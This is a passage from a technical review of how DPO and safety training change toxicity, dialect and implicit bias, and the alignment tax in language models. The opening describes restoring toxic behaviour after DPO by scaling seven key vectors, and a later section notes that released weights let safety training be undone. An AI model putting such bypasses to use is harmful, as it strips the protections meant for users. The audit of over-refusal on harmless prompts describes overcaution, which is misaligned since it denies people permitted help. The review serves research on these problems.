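Each key vector kᵢ determines how strongly its value vector vᵢ is added, and the function σ passes on positive inputs and nearly blocks negative ones. Some value vectors made insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors but shifted the activations so that they matched the corresponding keys less well. If x · k falls from 2 to 0.2, for example, the toxic vector has little effect, but multiplying k by ten restores that effect. When Lee's team multiplied just seven keys by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

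This bypass is only part of how DPO works. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested several models by changing only the toxic neurons' activations, setting them to their values after DPO. This produced 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity. The toxic vectors survive the training, but most of the improvement comes from changes elsewhere in the model.

### Dialect prejudice before and after preference training

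Toxic words are easy to spot in a model's output, but a judgement about a speaker can carry a stereotype without naming any group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, introduced a test for this called matched guise probing. They gave a model a sentence in AAE, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and asked what the speaker tends to be like. They then repeated the question with the sentence in standard American English. The association between a trait and AAE is the average of

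log [P(trait | AAE text) / P(trait | standard text)]

A positive score means that the model links the trait more strongly to AAE speakers.

The team tested 12 versions of five models. When they asked GPT-3.5 directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives included "brilliant" and "imaginative". For speakers of African American English (AAE), the top five were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". The prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

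Hofmann's team compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, to examine the effect of training on human preferences. They rated the favourability of the top adjectives from −2 to 2. For open questions about African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

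Hofmann and colleagues correctly conclude that human feedback can widen the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. However, the gap widened because overt answers improved while covert prejudice stayed about the same, so this result shows harm that was missed rather than displaced. The comparison is also between two finished commercial models, which may differ in more than human feedback.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, removed that uncertainty by doing the training themselves. They applied three kinds of preference training, including DPO, to Llama 3 8B, mostly using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. They also applied DPO to Mistral 7B. Before this training, Llama linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral traits to standard English. This pattern persisted after all three methods,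 while the model's associations with openly named racial groups changed more. Mistral started with a different pattern, which also persisted.

When the AAE and standard texts had the same meaning, DPO shifted Llama's scores for all traits by similar amounts (a standard deviation of 0.03), so the traits' ranking barely changed. When the texts had different meanings, the shifts varied more across traits (0.20), almost as much as when groups were named openly (0.23). The claim that covert bias barely changes therefore rests on the overall pattern and the texts with matched meanings.

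The training was also fairly weak. The team updated only a small set of added parameters, and even the explicit associations with African Americans remained unfavourable on average. An ordinary amount of preference training evidently doesn't remove dialect prejudice, but the experiment can't rule out that much stronger training would.

Evidence from other kinds of stereotype also suggests that most implicit bias predates safety training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 versions of models saved during training. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to its opposite. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, most of this preference appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. It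 then changed little, even during preference training and reinforcement learning. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly reports that alignment training left the partisan structure of Llama 3.1 8B intact.

Dialect prejudice persists in newer systems. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements relevant to housing. All ten linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than they did standard American English.

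### Word associations in Llama 3

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that implicit bias grew. They wrote 9,232 prompts that tested the same associations directly and indirectly. An implicit prompt listed two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told the model to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. An explicit prompt asked how strongly the model agreed that one colour word was more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence.

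The team gave the prompts to two versions of Llama 3 70B, the base model and the aligned Instruct model, which Meta made by training the base model further. An unbiased model would never agree with the explicit stereotypes, and it would pair "black" with the negative word in 50% of the implicit prompts. Explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the Instruct model, but implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

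This rise meets the definition of displaced harm better than the dialect results do, because both versions share the same pretraining. But Meta's further training also taught the model to follow instructions. A base model that often misunderstands the task will often answer more or less at random, which pulls its score towards 50%. If it answered at random on about two thirds of the prompts and otherwise had the aligned model's 91.4% bias, its score would be 64%. The association could therefore have been equally strong before the further training but obscured by random answers. Testing this would require a model with the same instruction training but no safety training.

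### Whether "black" means race or colour

A more basic objection is that "black" in a word list may mean the colour. English links black with mourning and wrongdoing in many phrases that don't refer to people, and a model could pair "black" with "guilty" for that reason.

Sun's team tested this by changing the prompts. When they told the aligned model to consider black and white purely as colours, it still paired "black" with the negative word 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it paired the Black names with the negative word 38.5% of the time. This is below 50%, so the model slightly favoured the Black names.

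The objection is therefore largely right about how the model interprets the prompts. The test with names never mentioned race, so it was still indirect, and the aligned model showed no anti-Black bias on it. Sun and colleagues nevertheless count the colour pairings as bias, because a reader could plausibly interpret them as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but the 91.4% figure is poor evidence of how the model would treat a Black job applicant.

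Ambiguous words can't explain all implicit bias, however. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used a similar test with the words "transgender" and "cisgender", which have no second meaning. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". Without a comparison to base models, this result doesn't show whether training affected the bias.

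### What the activations reveal about race

To find out how the model represented the words, Sun's team used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They asked Llama 3 8B whether a placeholder referred to race or colour, and replaced its activations with those for "black" and "white" from the association prompts. They then calculated a race-blind score:

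score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

A positive score means that the copied activations made the model more likely to answer "color".

| Source of the activations | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in word lists | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Personal names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The aligned model treated "black" and "white" almost exactly like colours. Sun and colleagues argue that the base model represents both colour and race, while the aligned model overlooks race when the context is ambiguous, so its safety training has no effect on the answer.

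The aligned model's scores fit this explanation well, but the base model's are harder to interpret because they were close to zero even for personal names, which have nothing to do with colour. The base model may have responded only weakly to the question about race and colour. If so, a score near zero doesn't show that it represented both.

The team also had the 70B models describe their own activations in words. The aligned model gave 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model for implicit prompts and 60% fewer for explicit prompts, where its bias had fallen. So a model can represent race less and still give less biased answers. The explanation could still hold if the aligned model's representation of explicit prompts kept enough racial meaning to trigger a careful answer.

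An intervention provides better evidence that recognition matters. Sun's team took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the aligned 8B model was answering the implicit prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, removing a little over half of the excess above 50%. Inserting the activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

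The rest of the bias remained even when the model had a strong signal that the words referred to race. The 8B model also showed 61.1% explicit bias, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Sun's team therefore tested the mechanism in a model that was biased on both explicit and implicit prompts, rather than in the 70B model, which had learned to answer direct questions well.

### How much the result depends on the task

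Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, extended the comparison to seven recent models. The researchers, who work for the security company Enkrypt AI, used about 45,000 prompts covering nine types of bias, including caste, and seven tasks that they ranked from explicit to implicit. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice.

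The paper's main claim is that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones, but the scores don't support this as a general rule. In the table, the explicit average covers two tasks and the implicit average covers four.

| Model | Explicit: decisions | Implicit: sentence completion | Explicit average | Implicit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
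| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok-4.1, non-reasoning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4.1, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The models made the stereotyped choice 98.0% of the time when asked explicitly which of two people should get a role or resource, and 81.5% of the time in sentence completion, an implicit task. The sentence-completion figure is low partly because GPT-5.4-mini, which had by far the lowest score, supplied about 30% of the answers. Weighting each model equally gives averages of 99% and 90%. Every model was still more stereotyped when choosing between people than when completing sentences, and four of the seven had a higher explicit average than implicit average.

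The refusal rates better fit the pattern of suppressed explicit bias and persistent implicit bias. The models refused 16.1% of the decision prompts and 9.7% of the sentence completions, and for GPT-5.4-mini the rates were 22.9% and 1.6%. Some models seem to recognize overt questions about groups and decline them more often. But Kumar's team didn't test any base models, so they can't show that training redirected bias from one task to another.

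Some of the tasks also measure whether a model knows a stereotype, which isn't the same as applying it. In one implicit task, the model had to assign two people to roles "based on common societal perceptions". In another, it had to choose the caste that best fits a description such as "pure and sacred". A model could answer both as questions about what society believes.

The company's most useful finding is that models refused prompts with negative descriptions more often than those with positive ones. In the fill-in-the-blank task, they refused 8.7% of negative prompts about caste but only 1.0% of positive ones. For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. A model may therefore decline to call a Dalit caste polluted but readily call Brahmins pure, which conveys the same hierarchy. A harm metric that counts only insults would not count the second response.

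*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) provides better evidence of a gap between explicit and implicit bias. Its questions describe people whose group is either stated or implied by typical characteristics. All eight open-weight models were more biased with the implied cues when the context didn't settle the answer, but bias was close to zero when it did.

### Training and testing on indirect tasks

Most of these associations come from pretraining, and Yahia and colleagues recommend intervening in the pretraining data. However, their comparison of 25 data mixtures doesn't show a simple way to do this. Leaving out Reddit text reduced gender bias on two benchmarks, but racial bias rose on one and fell on the other. Developers will therefore probably have to deal with some implicit bias after pretraining.

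Checking whether safety training weakens implicit bias requires indirect tests before and after training, because a model may learn to answer direct questions more carefully while its associations stay the same. The tests should include dialect, names and unambiguous group words, as well as positive stereotypes.

The same kinds of task can also be used for training. Adding dialect to ordinary preference data doesn't seem to be enough. Barnhart's team translated about 75,000 of Anthropic's preference examples into African American English and trained Llama on them, but the overall pattern of covert bias persisted. The examples taught the model which answers people prefer, but didn't teach it to judge speakers of the two dialects alike. A more direct approach would give the model the same statement in both dialects and penalize any difference in how it judges the speaker.

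To strengthen the model's recognition of race, Sun's team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 431 examples that used "black" and "white" ambiguously and had answers about racial groups. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, close to the unbiased 50%. When they changed only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers, implicit bias fell just as far and explicit bias dropped from 61.1% to 11.5%. On BBQ, a separate benchmark, biased answers fell from 46.5% to 26.4%.

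This is a promising alternative to erasing the concept of race from a model. But many of the training answers also described discrimination, for example in how employers enforce workplace policies. The model may therefore have improved partly because it learned about prejudice, not just because it recognized race more often. The smaller improvement from inserting activations is a cleaner measure of the effect of recognition alone.

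Reasoning before answering may have a similar effect. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that enabling reasoning significantly reduced implicit bias in some types of model. It didn't reduce associations unrelated to social groups, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general.

Greater recognition of a person's race can also cause a new harm if the model responds by avoiding the person. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimate how reliable another participant's reports were in a guessing game. A reliability of 0.5 means a report carries no information, and the team counted this answer as declining to assess the person. In the most extreme case, a model declined to assess 46% of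 participants described as Black, compared with 9% of those described as white. When models did assess participants, they trusted the Black participants slightly more.

Suppose a model gives every participant it assesses a reliability of 0.7, and each declined case counts as 0.5. At those rates of declining, the average reliability is 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.61 for Black participants and 0.68 for white participants. An audit that leaves out the declined cases would find no difference. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate of declining.

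Sun's fine-tuning had a milder version of this side effect. The original model failed to give a clear answer to 0.7% of the BBQ questions. Fine-tuning only the early layers raised this to 3.7%, and fine-tuning the late layers or all layers raised it to about 17%. A developer who strengthens recognition should therefore also train the model to give useful answers, and count evasive answers as well as stereotyped ones.

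In Arnold's experiment, telling the models after each round whether a report had been true reduced the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records to below 0.02 in four of five configurations. Where a task has a verifiable answer, developers can similarly reward the model for judging people on the evidence. They should keep some of the indirect tests out of training, because a model can improve on the tests it trains on while remaining biased in ways those tests don't measure.

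## Capacity limits and interference between training goals

After Llama 3 was fine-tuned to recognize race more often, it showed less implicit bias but left more questions unanswered. The alignment tax is the general ability or usefulness that a model loses through safety training. People often attribute this loss to limited capacity, but they use "capacity" for three different problems, and only one is a shortage of capacity. The common argument is that a model has a fixed number of parameters, so improving one skill must weaken another. If that were right, some displaced harm would be unavoidable.

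### Lack of room, overwriting and lost data

A model lacks capacity when it has too few dimensions to keep apart everything it needs to represent. A larger model would relieve this problem. Overwriting, or catastrophic forgetting, happens when new training changes parameters that an old skill depended on, even though the model could have held both skills. A developer can prevent it without enlarging the model by changing how training updates the parameters. In the case of lost data, the model never learned the skill because the developer removed the examples of it before training.

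Welbl and colleagues trained two language models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in their data, which was strictly filtered for one and unfiltered for the other. The filtered model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. That comparison shows how large the damage was but not what caused it. Limited capacity can't explain the damage, because the unfiltered model of the same size reached a lower loss in the same number of training steps. Overwriting can't explain it either, because the team trained each model from scratch on a single goal.

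*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) similarly compares two 128-million-parameter models trained with identical settings. The model trained on the full corpus did better on two tests of prediction than the one trained on a corpus filtered with a blocklist. A larger model might have made up for some of the missing text, but that wouldn't mean the filtered model did worse because of its size.

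### Superposition

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of M numbers. It can represent a feature, such as toxicity or informality, as a direction in M-dimensional space. Up to M directions can be at right angles to one another, which lets a developer steer the model along one without affecting the others. If a model represents more than M features, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage and others (2022) called this superposition.

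The overlap between two directions of length one is their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.4 with the direction for informal speech. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 4 units away from informal speech. Steering against toxicity could therefore make a model worse at a dialect even if the toxicity classifier made no mistakes.

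In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring the sign. If a model represents N features in M dimensions, and N is greater than M, its most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

The bound comes from the sum of all the squared dot products, including each direction's product with itself. For N directions in M dimensions, this sum is at least N²/M. The N products of a direction with itself each equal 1, so subtracting them and dividing by the number of remaining products, N(N − 1), gives an average square of at least (N − M) / ((N − 1) × M). At least one overlap must be as large as the square root of this average.

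For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the bound is √(8 / (11 × 4)) = 0.43. With 8 dimensions it falls to √(4 / (11 × 8)) = 0.21, and with 12 dimensions it falls to zero. The true minimum in the 4-dimensional case is slightly higher than 0.43, because reaching the bound would require every pair to overlap equally, which is impossible for 12 directions in 4 dimensions.

Li's team trained a tiny language model on three repeating patterns over four symbols, which gave it 12 features to represent in 4 dimensions. Features typically had an entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the bound. When one pattern was rare in the training data, its features were even more entangled, and adding examples of it reduced their entanglement towards that of the other features.

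The number of dimensions stayed the same throughout, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement. The model had separated the rare features less well than its size allowed because it had seen too few examples of them. The experiment therefore shows how data affects entanglement but provides little evidence about how capacity does.

### Adding toxic data to Olmo-1B

A toxicity filter makes toxicity a rare feature, so the same reasoning predicts that filtering makes it harder to steer a model away from toxicity without side effects. Li's team tested this by training versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They added posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, in steps of 5% until the posts made up 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean web text constant so that a loss of clean text couldn't explain why any version did worse.

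The team used probes, simple classifiers that detect toxic text from a model's activations, to measure how well the models represented toxicity. Average probe accuracy was about one point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none, and probes on more parts of that model were very accurate.

They then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data, which worked best. Perspective API scored the models' output from 0 to 100 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each model's general ability declined.

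| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

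Although the 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model, it was less toxic after steering. Its advantage was large on ToxiGen, where the 4chan model under weak steering was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, with a much smaller increase in loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappeared when the models had similar losses. The clean model scored 13.3 under strong steering, with a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model scored 14.3 under medium steering, with a loss of 2.85.

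The losses also don't fit the explanation very well. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, the same amount of steering should have disturbed its other abilities less. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. The team measured entanglement only in the tiny model. In Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which can improve because a model has learned more about toxicity, even if other features still share toxicity's direction. So the experiment is good evidence that toxic data makes steering more effective, but weak evidence that less entanglement is the reason.

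### Which groups lose when a network shrinks

Compression tests the effect of limited capacity more directly, because it removes capacity from a network. In pruning, a common form of compression, a developer sets many of the network's weights to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that sort photos into 1,000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly more or less than average. Removing 90% lowered overall accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. The losses were concentrated in a few classes, while the gains were small. On a simpler task with ten classes, removing 90% of the weights affected only two classes, probably because the network still had enough weights left for the task.

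Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested whether compressing a network increases errors more for some groups than for others. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photos. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photos and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false-positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

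Those percentages make the difference look bigger than it was. The rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for women. The pruned networks also missed blond hair more often, and that increase was larger for women (from 19% to 27%) than for men (from 63% to 68%). The combined error rate grew by about a quarter for each sex. The difference by age was clearer, with growth of 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

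These image experiments show that a small drop in average accuracy can hide much larger losses for some groups, and that rare cases are especially vulnerable. The results are directly relevant when a developer compresses a model to run on a phone, but they are only an analogy for safety training, which doesn't remove any parameters.

### The alignment tax in larger models

Early results from Anthropic suggested that making a model safer doesn't reduce its performance once the model is large enough. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, reported that modest safety measures didn't reduce the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless.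 The small models got worse on a range of standard tests, but the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it contained some.

The team also trained reward models with a loss that combined the two goals:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered the smallest model's accuracy at judging helpfulness by 7.4%, but lowered the largest model's by only 1.5%. The goals do conflict, since a reward model trained on only one did worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large reward model can reconcile them by identifying harmful requests and scoring the answers accordingly. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the ability to produce harmful responses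 is easier to separate from general usefulness in larger models.

Small models' limited capacity could explain these findings, but so could overwriting, because larger models forget less during fine-tuning. Bai's team also acknowledges that the human feedback may have suited the large models better, since it came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The tests measured general ability, so a model could pass all of them and still have become worse at AAE.

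In more recent results, the alignment tax doesn't fall steadily as models get larger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on safety examples. Scores on an instruction-following test fell by 5.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 3.3 points for the 3-billion model and 7.0 points for the 7-billion model. All three are smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model that showed no alignment tax in 2022, so the results are compatible with that finding, but they show that factors other than size also matter.

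### An audit of 21 models

If limited capacity forced developers to choose between safety and usefulness, models of similar size that refuse fewer harmless requests should comply with more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for this pattern in more than 7 million responses to four benchmarks from 21 open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of those models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also labelled each response a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. On OR-Bench, the benchmark of borderline requests, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03.

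| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends heavily on one Indian model, Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.38, which suggests a moderate trade-off among the remaining models but could be due to chance.

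Qwen-2.5-7B is better evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. It is slightly smaller than Llama-3-8B but did better on both measures, and it never refused more than 3.3% of the harmless prompts on the other three benchmarks. A model of this size can evidently be both safe and helpful on such prompts. However, the harmful part of OR-Bench contains only 655 prompts, so Qwen's rate of unsafe answers there reflects a single response. The audit also didn't measure general ability, so Qwen may have become less capable in ways these benchmarks can't detect.

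The two judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (correlation of 0.99) but much less about harmful compliance (0.36). On ToxiGen, for example, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. One of the researchers checked 50 responses on which the judges disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge 94% of the time and with the other 82%. These figures can't both be right, because the two rates can't add up to more than 100% when the judges labelled every response differently.

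Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that post-training matters more than size or architecture, because models in the same family behave alike. The Qwen models fit this conclusion, with over-refusal on ToxiGen staying between 2.7% and 3.3% over three generations of 7-billion-parameter models. The Llama models all had low harmful compliance on ToxiGen, but their over-refusal rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 17.1% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. With so few generations, the differences between the two families weren't statistically significant. Models in a family also tend to share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, so their similar behavior can't be attributed to post-training alone.

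### Refusals by group in the audit

On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts.

As with the hateful posts that Im's team studied, refusal rates can differ between groups simply because more of the prompts about some groups are harmful. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 45% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are harmful and 40% of those about another, the model refuses 29% of the prompts about the first group and 21% of those about the second. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts as the whole benchmark:

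adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless) + P(refusal | group, harmful) × P(harmful)

With equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, the adjusted rate in this example is 25% for both groups. The adjustment changed none of the audit's group-by-group ToxiGen rates by more than 1.2 points. The mix of harmless and harmful prompts can't explain Llama's 16.3%, because that figure covers only harmless prompts. But the researchers didn't swap groups in identical sentences, so the prompts about Jewish people may have differed from the others in ways besides the group named.

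The paper also concludes that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. The evidence comes mainly from one model, Airavata, which complied with 9.0% of the harmful prompts about mental disability and 2.6% to 5.7% of those about other groups. Every other model complied with harmful prompts about at least one other group at least as often as with those about mental disability.

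### Replaying old data and changing the updates

If models of this size have room for both goals, better training should reduce the alignment tax. Replay, a long-standing method, mixes examples of older skills into the safety training to help the model retain them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared replay with their own method, OGPSA, which changes the model's weight updates rather than the training data.

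OGPSA computes the gradient of the loss on small sets of general examples, in this case one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It turns the two gradients into directions u₁ and u₂ of length one, at right angles to each other, and removes both from the safety gradient g:

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

Consider a model with two parameters, where the one general direction u is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g is (−0.6, 0.8). Training moves against the gradient, so an ordinary step of size h reduces the safety loss by 1.0h but increases the general loss by 0.6h. OGPSA changes g to (0, 0.8), so the step reduces the safety loss by only 0.64h and leaves the general loss unchanged. These figures hold only for small steps, and the directions shift as the model changes, so OGPSA recomputes them regularly. GOAL, the method for reducing over-refusal, also uses a projection, but it changes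 the gradients of the helpful examples and leaves the safety gradient unchanged.

The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Higher scores are better. The safety column shows the score on StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests. The other columns show accuracy on a very hard factual test and an instruction-following test.

| Training | Qwen: safety | Qwen: facts | Qwen: instructions | Llama: safety | Llama: facts | Llama: instructions |
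|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 | 97.3 | 0.7 | 57.1 |
| With replay | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 | 71.4 | 3.5 | 58.6 |
| With OGPSA | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 2.9 | 60.3 |

Replay restored factual accuracy but reversed much of the safety improvement, and it did little or nothing for instruction following. The training mixture may partly explain these results. Ordinary safety training used 4.0 million tokens and the version with replay used 25.2 million, so safety examples made up only about a sixth of the text. The general examples also came from a public dataset rather than the data originally used to train the models in these skills.

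OGPSA kept nearly all of the safety improvement. It recovered about four fifths of the points Qwen had lost on instruction following, but only about a third of those Llama had lost. The paper's summary score, an average of percentage changes on ten tests, rose from 33.9% to 39.1% for Qwen. The test of facts produced this increase, and the other nine tests together lowered the score. Scores on the test of facts start low because it is very hard, so a gain of a few points is a huge percentage change.

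The smallest model provides the best evidence that overwriting causes part of the tax. Ordinary safety training lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen's score on a test of stereotypes from 94.4 to 79.3, which is an example of displaced harm. With OGPSA, the model scored 96.7 on the same test and 85.4 on safety, compared with 86.5 on safety after ordinary training. Even this small model had enough capacity to do well on both, although ordinary training did not achieve this.

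OGPSA doesn't always work this well. Preference training (DPO) lowered Llama's stereotype score from 89.9 to 70.3, and OGPSA brought it back only to 75.9. Replay restored the score completely but left Llama hardly safer than before training.

OGPSA also protects only the skills that its general examples represent. When the team used only helpfulness examples with DPO, Qwen's factual accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 3.4% with both kinds of examples. A developer worried about displaced harm could add harmless AAE text or ordinary questions about minority groups to the examples, but the team didn't try this. OGPSA's extra calculations increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while replay took just over 4 hours.

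### Starting safety training earlier

Safety training might overwrite less if it began during pretraining, before the model's other skills had settled. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens to find the best time to start. Their safety material included harmful web pages rewritten with context about the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some runs, they also marked unsafe text with a special tag. They added the material from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Before adding it, they trained the models only on text they considered safe.

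Introducing safety material early didn't reduce general ability. The model that received it from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the model that never received it. Models that received it early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary sampling, and probes could distinguish safe from unsafe text more accurately using their activations.

Under ordinary sampling, models that started after 20% or 60% usually complied with fewer harmful requests than those that started from the beginning. When the team fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, those that had started after 20% held up best. Starting from the beginning worked best only with a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the unsafe tag.

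Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only shallow safety rules if it sees safety material before it has learned basic language. They didn't test this explanation. The amount of safety material can't explain why an intermediate start often worked best, because models that started earlier saw more of it. The results show that a model can distinguish harmful text more clearly without behaving more safely, which is another reason for caution about the probe results from Olmo-1B.

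### Keeping some toxic data

In Sam's experiment, the models that had seen only safe text were the least safe before any further training, which supports keeping some harmful material in pretraining. Li's team found their strongest evidence for this with DPO rather than steering. After DPO, the clean Olmo-1B scored 29.7 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, while the version with 10% 4chan data scored 13.0, with almost the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). The 4chan data helped much less with supervised fine-tuning, where the scores were 28.0 and 25.8. Adding more toxic data eventually stopped helping, and the score after DPO rose to 16.0 at 20%.

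This approach depends on the later training, because without it the 4chan model was much more toxic than the clean one. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop others from undoing that training. Rewriting harmful pages with context, as Sam's team did, might preserve the useful information at less risk, but neither team compared the two approaches.

Keeping toxic posts also wouldn't solve the problem Welbl's team found with African American English (AAE). Li's team measured toxicity with Perspective API and didn't test how well the models handled AAE. Posts from 4chan can't replace the harmless AAE text that a toxicity filter removes, so a developer who wants the model to learn the dialect has to keep the AAE text in the corpus.

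## Optimizing an imperfect harm score too far

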